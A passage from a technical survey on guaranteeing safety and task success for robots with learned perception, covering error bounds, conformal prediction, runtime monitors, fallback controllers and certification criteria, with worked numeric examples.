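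In the corridor, a robot limited to eight moves can guarantee success if the sensor error is at most one cell. If the bound is two cells, a first reading of 4 leaves cells 2 to 6 possible, and the robot needs nine moves in the worst case. To cover the reading of 2 taken in cell 8, the bound has to be six cells. Readings from 2 to 7 then don't rule out any cells, so the robot has to use the ten-move plan that ignores the camera.

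Allowing for more uncertainty doesn't always reduce performance this much. Miao and colleagues used data to estimate which states could have produced each reading of a cruise-control system, and had the controller act on the most dangerous of them. The method kept the vehicle safe in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, and increased the completion time by only 2.8% on average. They suggest that it may have failed in the other 12 because the estimated sets didn't always contain the true state.

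A larger numerical bound alone would not account for missed objects. If every image could contain an undetected obstacle, any route that depends on the camera might be blocked, so the robot could not be guaranteed to reach the goal along it.

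## Error bounds estimated from data and what they guarantee

An engineer can measure how far a network's estimates were from the truth in a set of recorded camera images, but cannot derive an error bound for the camera and its network from physics. A proof that uses these measurements has to assume something about images outside that set. The methods below differ mainly in that assumption, and therefore in what they prove.

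### Extending measured errors to nearby states

One option is to assume that the error changes gradually as the robot moves. Let e(x) be the error in state x, and suppose that for every pair of states

|e(x) − e(x')| ≤ L |x − x'|.

A Lipschitz constant L for the error is a limit on how much the error can change per unit of distance between states. If the engineer measures the error at points a distance d apart along a line, every state between them is within d/2 of a measured one, so the error there is at most the largest measured error plus L × d/2.

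Suppose the positioning robot's camera was off by at most 0.02 m at points 0.1 m apart, and L is 0.4. The error bound is then 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04 m. With the rule u = −y and a disturbance of up to 0.02 m, the robot is guaranteed to end each move within 0.06 m of zero. If L is 4, getting the same bound requires points 0.01 m apart, or ten times as many images on a line and a thousand times as many in three dimensions.

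This method can give a worst-case, non-probabilistic guarantee of safety or success. But measurements alone can't establish L, because the steepest change may lie between two measured points. The error can also jump, for example when an object enters the edge of the image. If light or weather affects the error, the engineer has to sample those conditions as well.

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the network and the relation between states and images are smooth. It combines the resulting error bound with a robust controller that keeps the robot near the sampled states. The bound and the controller depend on each other, because a larger error takes the robot farther from the samples, where the error may be larger still.

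Suppose the engineer measured the positioning robot's error only at zero, where it was 0.02 m. At a distance r from zero, the error is at most 0.02 + L × r, so after the next move the robot is at most 0.04 + L × r from zero. If L is 0.4, this bound approaches 0.04 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.067 m, over many moves. If L is 1 or more, the bound grows with every move and the proof fails.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2021) build an error bound into a safety filter in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall to its distance from the wall divided by one second. If the robot appears to be 0.10 m away but the estimate may be off by 0.05 m, the filter has to limit the speed to 0.05 m/s instead of 0.10 m/s. This guarantees that the robot stays safe, but not that it completes its task.

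*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fitted error bound instead of a Lipschitz bound. According to the paper, Lipschitz bounds can be rigorous, but they typically make a planner's constraints too conservative or too irregular to optimize easily.

### Checking the controller against a model of the camera

The checks in the previous section replace the camera with a program that generates its images. This generator takes the state x and a few extra numbers s, which represent everything else that affects the image, such as light and dirt. The generator, the perception network and the controller together form one function from x and s to a command. If the generator is itself a neural network, tools that bound a network's output can bound the command for all x and s in a box, and a reachability tool can then use those bounds to compute which states the robot could reach over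 time.

The result is a worst-case guarantee of safety or success for every s in the chosen range, but only for images the generator can produce.

Geng and colleagues compare two types of generator. Physics-based models, such as ray tracing for a laser scanner, are simple enough to analyse but miss random effects such as reflected beams. Learned generators capture more of these effects but are hard to verify at the pixel level with the controller in the loop. Geng and colleagues consider it an open question whether learned generators are valid substitutes for real surroundings.

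Even if the generated images closely match real ones, the engineer would still have to show that every real image lies within some distance of a generated one, and then check the network on all images within that distance. For the weighted-sum network in the previous section, a difference of 1/255 in every pixel value can shift the estimate by 0.85 m. The error bound could therefore be very large even if the generator's errors are too small to see.

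### Perception contracts

With a perception contract, the engineer starts from the controller. A calculation shows which errors the controller can handle in each state, and tests then check whether the network stays within those limits. For the positioning robot with u = −y, a disturbance of up to 0.02 m and a goal of radius 0.06 m, a suitable contract for the error v is

|v| ≤ max(0.04, |x| − 0.04).

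Within 0.08 m of zero, the contract limits the error to 0.04 m, so the next move ends inside the goal. Farther out, every move brings the robot at least 0.02 m closer to zero. A robot that starts 1 m from zero therefore reaches the goal within 47 moves, even though the contract allows an error of up to 0.96 m at the start.

The calculation guarantees success in the worst case if the network meets the contract in every state the robot visits. For a learned network, the evidence that it does usually comes from tests. If n independent test images contain no violation, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 images, the limit is 0.1% per reading, so the chance of at least one violation in 47 moves could still be as high as 4.7%. This figure assumes that the test images come from the same mix of states and conditions that the robot will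 encounter.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of recorded errors into a bound with a stated probability of holding for the next case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Finish training the network and leave it unchanged.
2. Collect N new cases in which the truth is known, and record the network's error in each. These are the calibration errors.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
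4. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and use as the bound the error in place k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The next error is then at or below the bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration errors and a miss rate α of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

The proof assumes only that the N calibration errors and the next error are equally likely to occur in any order, an assumption called exchangeability. If no two errors are equal, the next error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the sorted list of all the errors. It therefore falls in one of the first k places with probability k/(N + 1), which is 95/100 in the example. The argument works for any distribution of errors and any network, though a poor network gets a larger bound.

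If k is larger than N, no recorded error is large enough and the bound is infinite. A finite bound needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration errors, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5% and 99 for a miss rate of 1%.

The probability is taken over both the calibration cases and the next case, so the bound from a particular calibration set may have lower coverage than the stated probability. If the bound is the largest of 50 calibration errors, its coverage averages 50/51, or about 98%, across calibration sets, but one set in ten gives a bound with coverage below 95.5%.

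Coverage is also an average over easy and difficult cases. A bound with 95% coverage can fail on every image taken near the edge of a runway if fewer than 5% of the images are taken there.

### When the controller changes the errors

A robot's controller influences which images its camera takes, and this can break exchangeability. Suppose a camera's error is at most 0.02 m in most of a room but 0.3 m near the windows. During calibration, a cautious controller keeps the robot near the windows only 1% of the time, so a bound of 0.02 m has 99% coverage. If a faster controller then takes wider turns and the robot spends 20% of its time near the windows, coverage falls to 80% with the same camera in the same room.

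*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter, or shield, for an aircraft on a taxiway, using a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. The paper divides the aircraft's position and heading into 15 states. Conformal prediction turns each camera image into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in that set. An action is acceptable if the robot's chance of failure within five steps would be below a limit, assuming the robot saw perfectly from then on and acted as safely as possible.

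Scarbro and colleagues would like to prove that, with the chosen probability, every action the shield allows is acceptable in the true state. This would require calibration images from the states that the shielded robot visits, but theirs come from an unshielded robot acting at random. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, rebuilding the shield from them and repeating the process, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage here only for one image from the same source as the calibration images.

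The proven safety result for whole runs applies only to a robot that sees perfectly and always has an allowed action. If each action may carry a risk of up to λ, the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is about 96%, which is almost no reassurance.

The shield guarantees only safety, and it can make the task harder to finish. Scarbro and colleagues calculated the robot's chances of failing, getting stuck and completing runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% made failures less likely, but it also enlarged the sets of possible states, so the robot more often had no allowed action. Compared with a robot whose shield used the network's single best estimate, it was more likely to complete its run at 95% coverage but less likely at higher coverage, because it got stuck. These calculations draw a new perception error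 at every step, so they don't account for errors that persist from one image to the next.

### From one reading to a whole run

A guarantee for one reading becomes much weaker over a long task. If the coverage is 99.8% at each step and the errors are independent, the probability that every error in a 500-step run stays inside the bound is 0.998^500, or about 37%. A robot that takes five readings a second completes 500 steps in 100 seconds.

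If the errors aren't independent, we can infer little about whole runs from the 99.8% coverage per step. The misses could all fall in the same 0.2% of runs, leaving the other 99.8% with none. But the coverage would be the same if every run had exactly one miss in its 500 steps, and then no run would be free of misses.

Even if misses at different steps are not independent, the chance of at least one miss is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step (the union bound). To be 99% sure that a run of 500 steps has no miss, the engineer can allow a miss rate of 0.01/500 = 0.00002 per step. Conformal prediction then needs at least 1/0.00002 − 1 = 49,999 calibration errors for each step. Readings within a run depend on one another, so each run supplies only one error per step. The engineer needs 49,999 runs, which contain about 25 million readings.

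Treating a whole run as one case requires much less data. The engineer records the largest error in each run and applies the conformal formula to those numbers, so 99 runs are enough for 99% coverage. The bound is then the largest error in any of the 99 runs, which may be too large for the controller to tolerate. But if a worst-case proof shows that the controller succeeds for every error up to that bound, the next run succeeds with probability at least 99% (1 − d, with d = 0.01).

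### Bounds for each region under a fixed controller

Geng and colleagues make the whole-run method less cautious by dividing the state space into regions. For each region, they record the largest error in each calibration run and calculate a conformal bound from those errors. The accepted miss rates of the regions add up to the miss rate for the whole run. If nine regions equally share a total miss rate of 5%, each gets about 0.56%, which requires at least 179 calibration runs. A reachability tool then applies each region's bound whenever the robot might be in that region.

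Geng and colleagues prove that the robot stays inside the calculated sets for a whole run with probability at least 1 − α, taken over the calibration runs, the starting state and the perception errors. They use this result to prove safety, but it would also prove task success if the last set lay inside the goal. The controller must be the same in calibration and in use, and the starting states and conditions must come from the same distribution. If the engineer retunes the controller after seeing the result, the calibration runs are no longer valid.

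The regions are chosen by a search that favours small bounds in places the robot visits often or early, because early errors have more time to grow. The search uses different runs from those that set the bounds. If it used the same ones, it could choose regions where those runs happened to have small errors.

One test used Mountain Car, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill, with a network that estimated its position from blurred images. The target was for the error bounds to hold through all 90 steps in 95% of runs. A union bound over the steps would have needed 1,799 runs, more than the 1,500 available to set the bounds. With seven regions, the calculated sets of states were 21% smaller in total than those from the best version of an earlier method that varied the bound over time. The bounds held throughout 95.2% of 2,000 test runs. However, verification took 256 hours instead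 of about 48, because a set of states that spans several regions splits into branches, and the tool has to follow each branch separately.

In a second test, a one-tenth-scale model racing car used a laser scanner to take a corner. With nine regions, the method proved that the car stayed about 21 cm from the walls, compared with 20 cm for the earlier method, and the total size of the sets was almost the same. Dividing the state space therefore helps most when the error varies strongly between regions and the reachability calculation can use that variation.

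This work extends a 2025 method by Waite and colleagues that gave every region the same miss rate. Letting the rates differ usually made the sets smaller, but only slightly. With nine regions in the racing test, the sets' total area fell from 2.498 to 2.456 square metres.

### Covering every path through an environment

A robot that chooses its route from its own map can't easily repeat the same kind of run for calibration. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore use the worst error over every path the robot could take, so a change of route doesn't affect the guarantee.

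The robot has to reach a goal while staying at least 4 m from people, 2 m from trucks, 1 m from cars and 0.5 m from trees. It builds a map of square cells and gives each cell a probability for every label. These probabilities come from an inaccurate sensor model, so the planner can't rely on them directly. In each calibration environment, the engineer finds the lowest probability the map ever gave to a correct label and subtracts it from 1 to get that environment's error. The conformal formula turns these errors into a bound s. In a new environment, the planner keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − s.

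Suppose s is 0.9, and a cell is a tree with probability 0.7, a person with probability 0.2 and each other class with probability below 0.1. The planner keeps the labels "tree" and "person", so the robot stays 4 m away in case the cell is a person. If this leaves no route to the goal, the robot explores until the map improves.

Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that the robot completes its task with probability at least 1 − α, taken over environments and calibration sets. They also give a version for a calibration set that has already been collected. Conformal prediction alone does not guarantee task success, so the proof also needs strong assumptions. They assume that the robot knows its own position, that its sensor sees in all directions, that every cell in range returns a measurement, and that exploration leads to a usable route after a finite number of attempts. The last assumption excludes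 the case in which the robot stays safe but never finds a way through.

The proof also requires the worst error over all paths, which nobody can calculate because there are infinitely many. In practice, Sundarsingh and colleagues used ten paths in each of 50 simulated environments. They then tested three planners in 61 others:

| Planner | Target | Runs in which every true label was kept | Tasks completed | Average path |
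|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Sets based on the map's own probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Sets based on the map's own probabilities | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label only | None | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

More tasks succeeded than would be expected from the label figures, because a wrong label often has no effect on the route. Most failures of the other two planners involved partly hidden objects, such as a person labelled as a tree on the map. The result of 93.4% for a target of 95% is within the variation expected from 61 environments.

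When Sundarsingh and colleagues changed the number and position of the trees and moved the time of day to dawn and dusk, the share of runs that kept every true label fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, below the 90% target. The guarantee didn't apply to these environments, but the robot still completed 93.4% of its tasks because the planner was cautious.

The experiments also included a real robot, with targets of 90%, 95% and 99% and calibration data from the simulator. Fifty calibration environments are too few for the 99% target, which needs at least 99 environments. With fewer, the planner can claim 99% coverage only by keeping every label for every cell.

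### A fitted error limit

VISION-SLS estimates its error bounds without conformal prediction. It passes each image through a large pre-trained vision network, then reduces the output to a few numbers that depend almost linearly on the robot's state. Leeman and colleagues train this reduction to keep the information needed to work out the state. They then fit a smooth curve meant to lie above the recorded errors, which gives an error limit for each state. The fit penalises errors above the curve but doesn't forbid them.

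A planner chooses the robot's route and its responses to later readings together. It calculates a tube around the route, containing every state the robot could reach, and keeps that tube clear of obstacles. It can also require the tube to end inside the goal. Because the error limit varies with the state, the planner can detour through places where the camera works better. In a simulated car park with an obstructed overhead view, the planned route avoided the obstructed area, while a planner that ignored perception error when choosing its route sent the robot through it.

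The proof guarantees safety and task success as long as every error stays within the fitted limit. It involves no probability, so it doesn't show how often errors exceed the limit. In the car park, a limit fitted to 50 images contained 91.4% of the errors at 500 random states, and one fitted to 500 images contained 99%. If errors were independent, 99% coverage would keep every error within the limit in about 74% of 30-step runs.

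The car nevertheless reached its goal in 98.5% of 750 simulated runs, so most errors above the limit probably did no harm. It violated a constraint in 1.6% of runs. Errors above the limit could explain these violations, but so could the software, because Leeman and colleagues left out the proof's allowance for approximating the robot's motion with linear equations.

Coverage measured on random states can also be misleading for a planned route, because the planner favors places where the fitted limit is low. If the limit is too low in one part of the car park, the planner is more likely to send the car there.

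Leeman and colleagues tested their method on a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with a constant error limit that contained 99.8% of the errors along the route. If errors were independent, the chance that all of them would stay within the limit over the planned 60 steps would be about 89%. The robot stayed inside its tube in all three runs, which shows the method works on hardware, but three successes are too few to rule out a true success rate below 40%.

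### Objects the network misses

A bound on position errors doesn't cover an obstacle that the network fails to detect. Conformal prediction can include such cases if the engineer counts a missed obstacle as an infinite error. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration runs contain a missed obstacle. For 95% coverage, the bound is the 951st smallest error, which is finite. For 99%, it is the 991st, which is infinite. The misses therefore limit the coverage that any finite bound can have, however accurately the network locates the obstacles it detects.

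A guarantee of safety needs a separate figure for the chance of missing an obstacle. Taking more images may not reduce that chance much because, as Ravichandran and colleagues noted in their work on CORE, a safety system for robots in unfamiliar surroundings, a danger that is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next. If each image misses an obstacle with probability 10%, five images in a row would all miss it only once in 100,000 cases if the misses were independent, but the chance can stay close to 10% when they are strongly correlated.

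## Checking the error bound while the robot runs

An error bound estimated from recorded images can fail while the robot is running. The robot can sometimes detect this from its own readings, because if no state fits both the prediction and the new reading, at least one of the assumptions is false.

### When no state is left

In the eight-cell corridor, the sensor's claimed error is at most one cell. If the robot reads 2 and then moves left once, its belief set is {1, 2}. If the next reading is 7, no possible state remains and the alarm sounds, as in the glare example. The alarm doesn't identify which assumption is false. One of the readings may be off by more than one cell, or someone may have carried the robot down the corridor.

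Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this test into an optimization problem for systems that switch between linear models. A solver looks for a combination of starting state, disturbances and sensor errors, all within their bounds, that would produce the recorded readings. If no such combination exists, the model is wrong. The test requires no list of possible faults, and it never gives a false alarm while the bounds hold.

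Programs that enclose the belief set in a simpler shape also avoid false alarms, but the extra states in that shape can hide a contradiction. *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) gives an example of a measurement that reveals a fault when the enclosure is tight but not when it is looser. A larger error bound also makes contradictions harder to detect. If the corridor sensor could be off by three cells, readings of 2 and then 7 would both fit a robot that had moved from cell 5 to cell 4.

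### Biased readings that agree with each other

Suppose the robot is in cell 8 and every reading is four too low. The first reading is 4, which leaves cells 3, 4 and 5 as possibilities. The robot follows its plan of four moves left and four moves right, going to cell 4 and back to cell 8, and its readings are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A robot that started in cell 5 with every reading one too low would get the same readings, so no alarm sounds, and the robot stops in cell 8 with the belief set {5}.

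Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove a general result for linear systems. An attack on the sensors or the motion is undetectable exactly when the readings match those of an undisturbed run from some starting state, because no calculation on the readings can then tell the two runs apart.

The test can miss slow drift in the same way. Take the positioning robot with u = −y, a claimed disturbance of up to 0.02 m and a claimed sensor error of up to 0.05 m. If the sensor's error grows by 0.02 m per move and there is no real disturbance, the robot ends up a metre from zero after 51 moves. Every reading after the first move is 0.02 m, which fits a robot near zero with a steady disturbance. If the error instead grows by 0.05 m per move, the allowed disturbance can account for only part of the growth, and the test detects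 the fault within 21 moves even if the ordinary errors mask it as much as possible. Harirchi and Ozay call such a fault T-detectable, meaning that no T consecutive readings could come from both the faulty system and the healthy one.

Making extra moves to test the sensor doesn't always help. In a corridor without walls, a constant sensor bias looks the same as a different starting cell, whatever the robot does, and Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that added test signals can't eliminate undetectable attacks on linear systems. If the corridor has walls and the robot has a bumper, it can run a test that doesn't depend on the camera or the light. After its fourth move left, the robot's belief set is {1}, so a fifth should touch the wall. But the robot is really in cell 4, so it moves to cell 3 without touching anything, and the alarm sounds. The extra move brings the plan to nine moves, one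 too many if the robot has only eight.

### Checking one sensor against another

A second sensor can expose a bias in the first if the two fail for different reasons. The robot computes the set of states that fits each reading, and if the two sets don't overlap, at least one sensor has exceeded its bound. With three sensors, the robot can reject a faulty one that disagrees with the other two. But if two cameras in the same fog give the same wrong position, the robot may reject a correct laser scanner instead. *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (2022) notes that several groups of sensors may each be consistent, although only some of the groups fit the true state.

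*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) applies this kind of check to whole perception systems. It finds the smallest set of faults that would explain all the failed checks, and derives a limit on how many faults the checks can identify. The smallest set isn't always the right one, since a shared cause can make many modules fail at once.

A microphone can warn of an approaching hazard that a camera can't see. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), an acoustic detector caught 88% of hidden approaches in recordings, on average 1.69 seconds before the hazard came into view. It also gave 107 false alarms per hour, though this figure comes from only about six minutes of hazard-free sound. At that rate, a robot that stopped for every alarm would stop about every 34 seconds.

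### What each monitor can prove

Other monitors look for unfamiliar images or for behaviour that changes erratically over time:

| Monitor | What it compares | What it can miss | What an alarm proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-set test | A reading with the predicted states | Consistent bias and slow drift | A sensor, disturbance or model assumption is false |
| Cross-check | Readings from different sensors | Errors that the sensors share | At least one sensor has exceeded its bound, if both have firm bounds |
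| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | An image with the training images | Wrong estimates from familiar-looking images | Nothing about the size of the error |
| Temporal consistency | Successive estimates or planned actions | Steady errors | Nothing about the size of the error |

A common detector of unfamiliar inputs is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct training images. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. Other detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a detector of this type predicted task failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.63 to 0.78 on two groups of robot tasks, where guessing would give 0.5.

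A series of small errors on ordinary images can make a robot fail, and an unfamiliar image doesn't always cause a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, argues that judging inputs one at a time can't fully capture failures that build up from related errors. Its monitor, Sentinel, checks whether a policy's successive action plans agree and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. The second check is needed because a policy's plans can agree even when it is moving toward the wrong object.

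### Missed and false alarms in tests

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on two vision-language-action policies in simulation. One monitor sounds an alarm when the robot's gripper has hardly moved for some time. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tests a learned monitor in simulation and on a real robot packing reels, where the monitor triggers preset recovery actions. In *Borrowed Eyes* (2026), a walking robot's camera tracks a small drone, and a check compares the drone's width in the image with the width expected at the measured distance.

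| Test | Failures or errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *RESCUE*, OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | 88% of failed runs | 7.3% of successful runs |
| *RESCUE*, π0.5, simulated | 52% of failed runs | 7.0% of successful runs |
| *RoboMonitor*, simulated sorting | 11 of 12 failures | None in 40 trials |
| *RoboMonitor*, real packing | 15 of 18 failures | None in 40 trials |
| *Borrowed Eyes*, real flights | 43 of 89 wrong distances | 0.35% of valid images |

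The two *RESCUE* results are for the movement monitor, which was set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. A learned monitor with the same target gave false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs. The packing results are more encouraging, and the robot recovered from 13 of the 15 failures the monitor detected. However, 40 trials without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 7% per trial. In the drone flights, a looser threshold let the estimator mistake a ladder's distance for the drone's, and the drone drifted 0.68 m off course.

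An alarm can also come too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted the simulated runs from saved points to find out when each failure was still avoidable. Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs, only 14 contained a point from which the policy would probably have succeeded by carrying on. A scripted recovery, in which the arm backs off before trying again, raised this to 34. In the runs that were recoverable by carrying on, more than half of each monitor's alarms came after the last point from which success was likely.

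They also calculated whether stopping and resetting after an alarm saves time, assuming that a reset takes as long as ten typical successful runs. A false alarm loses more time than the reset itself takes, while a correct alarm at the start of a failing run saves only about a quarter of a reset's time. Even a monitor that detected every failure could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before it lost time overall. On OpenVLA-OFT, the movement monitor still lost more time than it saved when a reset took only as long as two successful runs. The calculation doesn't include the value of preventing a collision, because all the failures were runs that reached the time limit.

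### A fallback that works without the suspect sensor

After an alarm, the robot needs a fallback that doesn't use the suspect sensor and is guaranteed to work from every state in which the alarm can sound. The vehicle in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) had no such fallback. After losing the guideline it followed by camera, it used the same camera to estimate its own movement and find the way back. It recovered in 86.6% of 119 cases, but in some of the others, errors in that estimate took it farther from the line.

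Some robots cannot simply stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the examples of robots that are balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, keep a fallback ready at all times. They first define a recovery set, a safe set in which the robot can stay using only trusted measurements. For a drone, this could be all the states in which it has landed in a field. At every step, the planner:

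1. takes the camera's estimate and every error within the claimed bound;
2. chooses the next command for the task together with a fallback plan that begins with the same command and uses only trusted measurements;
3. checks that the fallback plan avoids forbidden states and ends in the recovery set, whatever the allowed errors and disturbances.

If an alarm sounds at the next step, the robot continues with the fallback plan it already has, so it doesn't need the new estimate, which may be badly wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It kept a landing area on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had a plan for landing on the far side. A drone whose planner looked for a fallback only after the camera failed came down on the road.

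The proof assumes that the alarm sounds no later than the first error outside the bound. If the alarm comes later, the fallback has to work from every state the robot could reach in the meantime. RoboMonitor takes about 0.2 seconds to process each set of observations, and a vehicle moving at 5 m/s travels a metre in that time.

Sinha and colleagues limit the chance of a missed alarm with conformal prediction, using the detector's score at the first excessive error in each calibration run. They tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose network was trained only on clear mornings. The claimed error bound was 1.3 m for position and 7° for heading, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. With 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed below the calculated limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even when the accepted risk was as low as 5%. At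 an accepted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that braked would otherwise have failed. The guarantees hold only if the mix of weather is the same in calibration and use.

After braking, the aircraft is safe but hasn't finished taxiing, and the method has no way to resume the task. Designers usually include a camera because the trusted sensors aren't enough for the task, so a fallback without the camera can rarely complete it. The corridor is an exception, because the ten-move plan that ignores the sensor still works after an alarm if enough time remains. A backup goal chosen at planning time can also preserve part of the task.

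False alarms also reduce task success. If a monitor gives a false alarm on 0.1% of readings and these alarms are independent, about 39% of 500-reading runs end in an unnecessary fallback.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) also proves its guarantee for the fallback controller. It certifies a tube around the recovery path, and from anywhere inside that tube a trusted recovery controller brings the robot back to the path. The controller in normal use can therefore be learned or experimental, but the proof doesn't show that it will finish the task.

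Continuing after a camera fault can be worse than stopping. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested two learned policies with blacked-out and frozen cameras and found that changes which improved task success didn't consistently reduce physical risk.

### Correcting the estimate while the task continues

The method of Miao and colleagues, in which the controller acts on the most dangerous state that fits the network's estimate, tries to keep the robot working. The proof of safety makes three assumptions:

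- With exact estimates, the controller keeps the vehicle inside a known safe set R.
- The set of states computed from each network output contains the true state.
- A risk function ranks the states so that any command that keeps one state in R also keeps every less risky state in R.

In their cruise-control system, one network locates the car ahead and another finds the lane. A third network, trained on pairs of true states and estimates, produces the set of possible states. It is a Bayesian neural network, which has random weights, so repeated queries with the same estimate give different outputs. The program collects these outputs, discards those outside R and passes the riskiest of the rest to the controller. For example, if the car ahead could be anywhere from 12 to 22 m away, the controller acts as if the car were 12 m away.

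If the assumptions hold, the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. A command that keeps the chosen state in R therefore keeps the true state there too, and the same argument applies at the next step. Like certainty equivalence in the section on reachable sets, this works only if a single state is the worst case. Braking usually meets this condition, since braking hard enough for a car 12 m ahead is also hard enough for one 22 m ahead. Steering may not meet it, because if the vehicle could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other.

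Miao and colleagues trained the Bayesian network on data from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. They then tested every combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods, 54 in all. With exact estimates, every run was safe. With the perception networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe, which left 15 unsafe runs for each steering method. The correction kept those nine safe and also made safe all 15 of the unsafe runs with a simple geometric method, 12 with the Stanley method and 6 with Pure Pursuit.

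The runs it rescued also reached the end of the road, though they took 1.0% to 5.2% longer than runs with exact estimates. This is an advantage over a fallback that stops the vehicle, but the theorem guarantees only safety, not that the vehicle will reach the end.

The second assumption failed in the 12 runs that stayed unsafe. On data kept out of training, only 91.2% of the sets contained the true state. If misses were independent, the chance of no misses in 50 consecutive readings would be about 1%, so the theorem would rarely cover a whole run. The good results therefore depend partly on misses that did no harm. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method of learning the sets from data has this problem. They chose the weights in the risk function by trial and error, and all the tests were in simulation.

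The method offers one check on its assumptions. If every state in the estimated set lies outside R, the program has no state to pass to the controller. This can't happen while the assumptions hold, so it would mean that at least one has failed, and the vehicle could switch to a fallback.

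## Worst-case guarantees as a criterion for certification

Miao and colleagues' correction kept 42 of 54 simulated runs safe, although their theorem would rarely have covered a whole run. A certifier, the person or organisation that decides whether a robot may enter service, has to judge whether a record like this is good enough. A worst-case guarantee seems to make that decision easier, because a proof is either valid or not, but its value depends on what the developer has to prove and who checks the assumptions.

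### What a certifier needs

A certifier needs five things. For the positioning robot, which has to stop near zero on a line, they might look like this:

| Part | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the robot will do | It stops within 0.10 m of zero |
| Operating domain | Where and when the claim holds | One indoor track with a dry floor and the lamps on, starting within 1 m of zero |
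| Assumptions | What the proof takes for granted | The disturbance is at most 0.02 m per move, and the sensor error at most 0.05 m |
| Evidence | Support for the claim and the assumptions | A proof for the controller, and measurements of the sensor and the floor |
| Pass mark | The result that separates a pass from a failure | The controller tolerates at least 1.5 times the measured sensor error |

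An assumption is checkable only if a measurement could contradict it. "The camera works properly" is too vague to contradict. "The position estimate is never more than 0.05 m off" is checkable because a single error of 0.06 m would refute it. However, no number of accurate readings can prove that the error will never exceed 0.05 m.

The certifier also has to set the pass mark before seeing the evidence. Otherwise the developer can propose whatever mark the robot meets.

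### Proving that a strategy exists, or that this controller wins

A certifier could require that a winning strategy exists for the task. Whether one exists depends on the task and the sensor, not on the controller of the robot being sold. In the eight-cell corridor, a robot that follows the ten-move plan always reaches cell 5, but one that simply follows its latest reading can stop in cell 4. Both would pass, because they have the same task and sensor. The criterion is more useful at the design stage. If no winning strategy exists, the certifier can reject any claim of guaranteed success without examining the controller.

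A stricter criterion is that this particular controller always succeeds for a stated error bound. The proof then covers the actual product, but the developer still chooses the bound. Suppose the positioning robot uses the rule u = −y, and its sensor can be off by 0.12 m. The developer claims a bound of 0.05 m and proves that, under this bound, the robot always stops within 0.07 m of zero. The proof is correct, but the robot may still stop 0.14 m away, outside the goal.

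A developer can also pass by narrowing the operating domain. Suppose the large errors occur only when evening sun shines into the lens. If the developer excludes direct sunlight from the domain, an error bound of 0.05 m may be true, but the certified robot will still fail on sunny evenings in a customer's room with a west-facing window.

Excluding a condition is reasonable if someone can enforce the exclusion, for instance by closing a blind. The certifier can therefore insist that an operator or a monitor can recognise every excluded condition before the robot starts. The developer should also state how much of the intended use remains. If the sun reaches the lens for 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift, the exclusion leaves about 92% of the working time.

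Limiting the starting states also narrows a claim. The proofs in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe cover very small sets of starting states. A certificate that mentions only "a proof of success" would omit this limit.

### Tolerated error as a pass mark

A third criterion requires the controller's tolerated error to exceed the actual sensor's error by a margin. The developer gets the tolerated error from the proof and measures the sensor's error separately.

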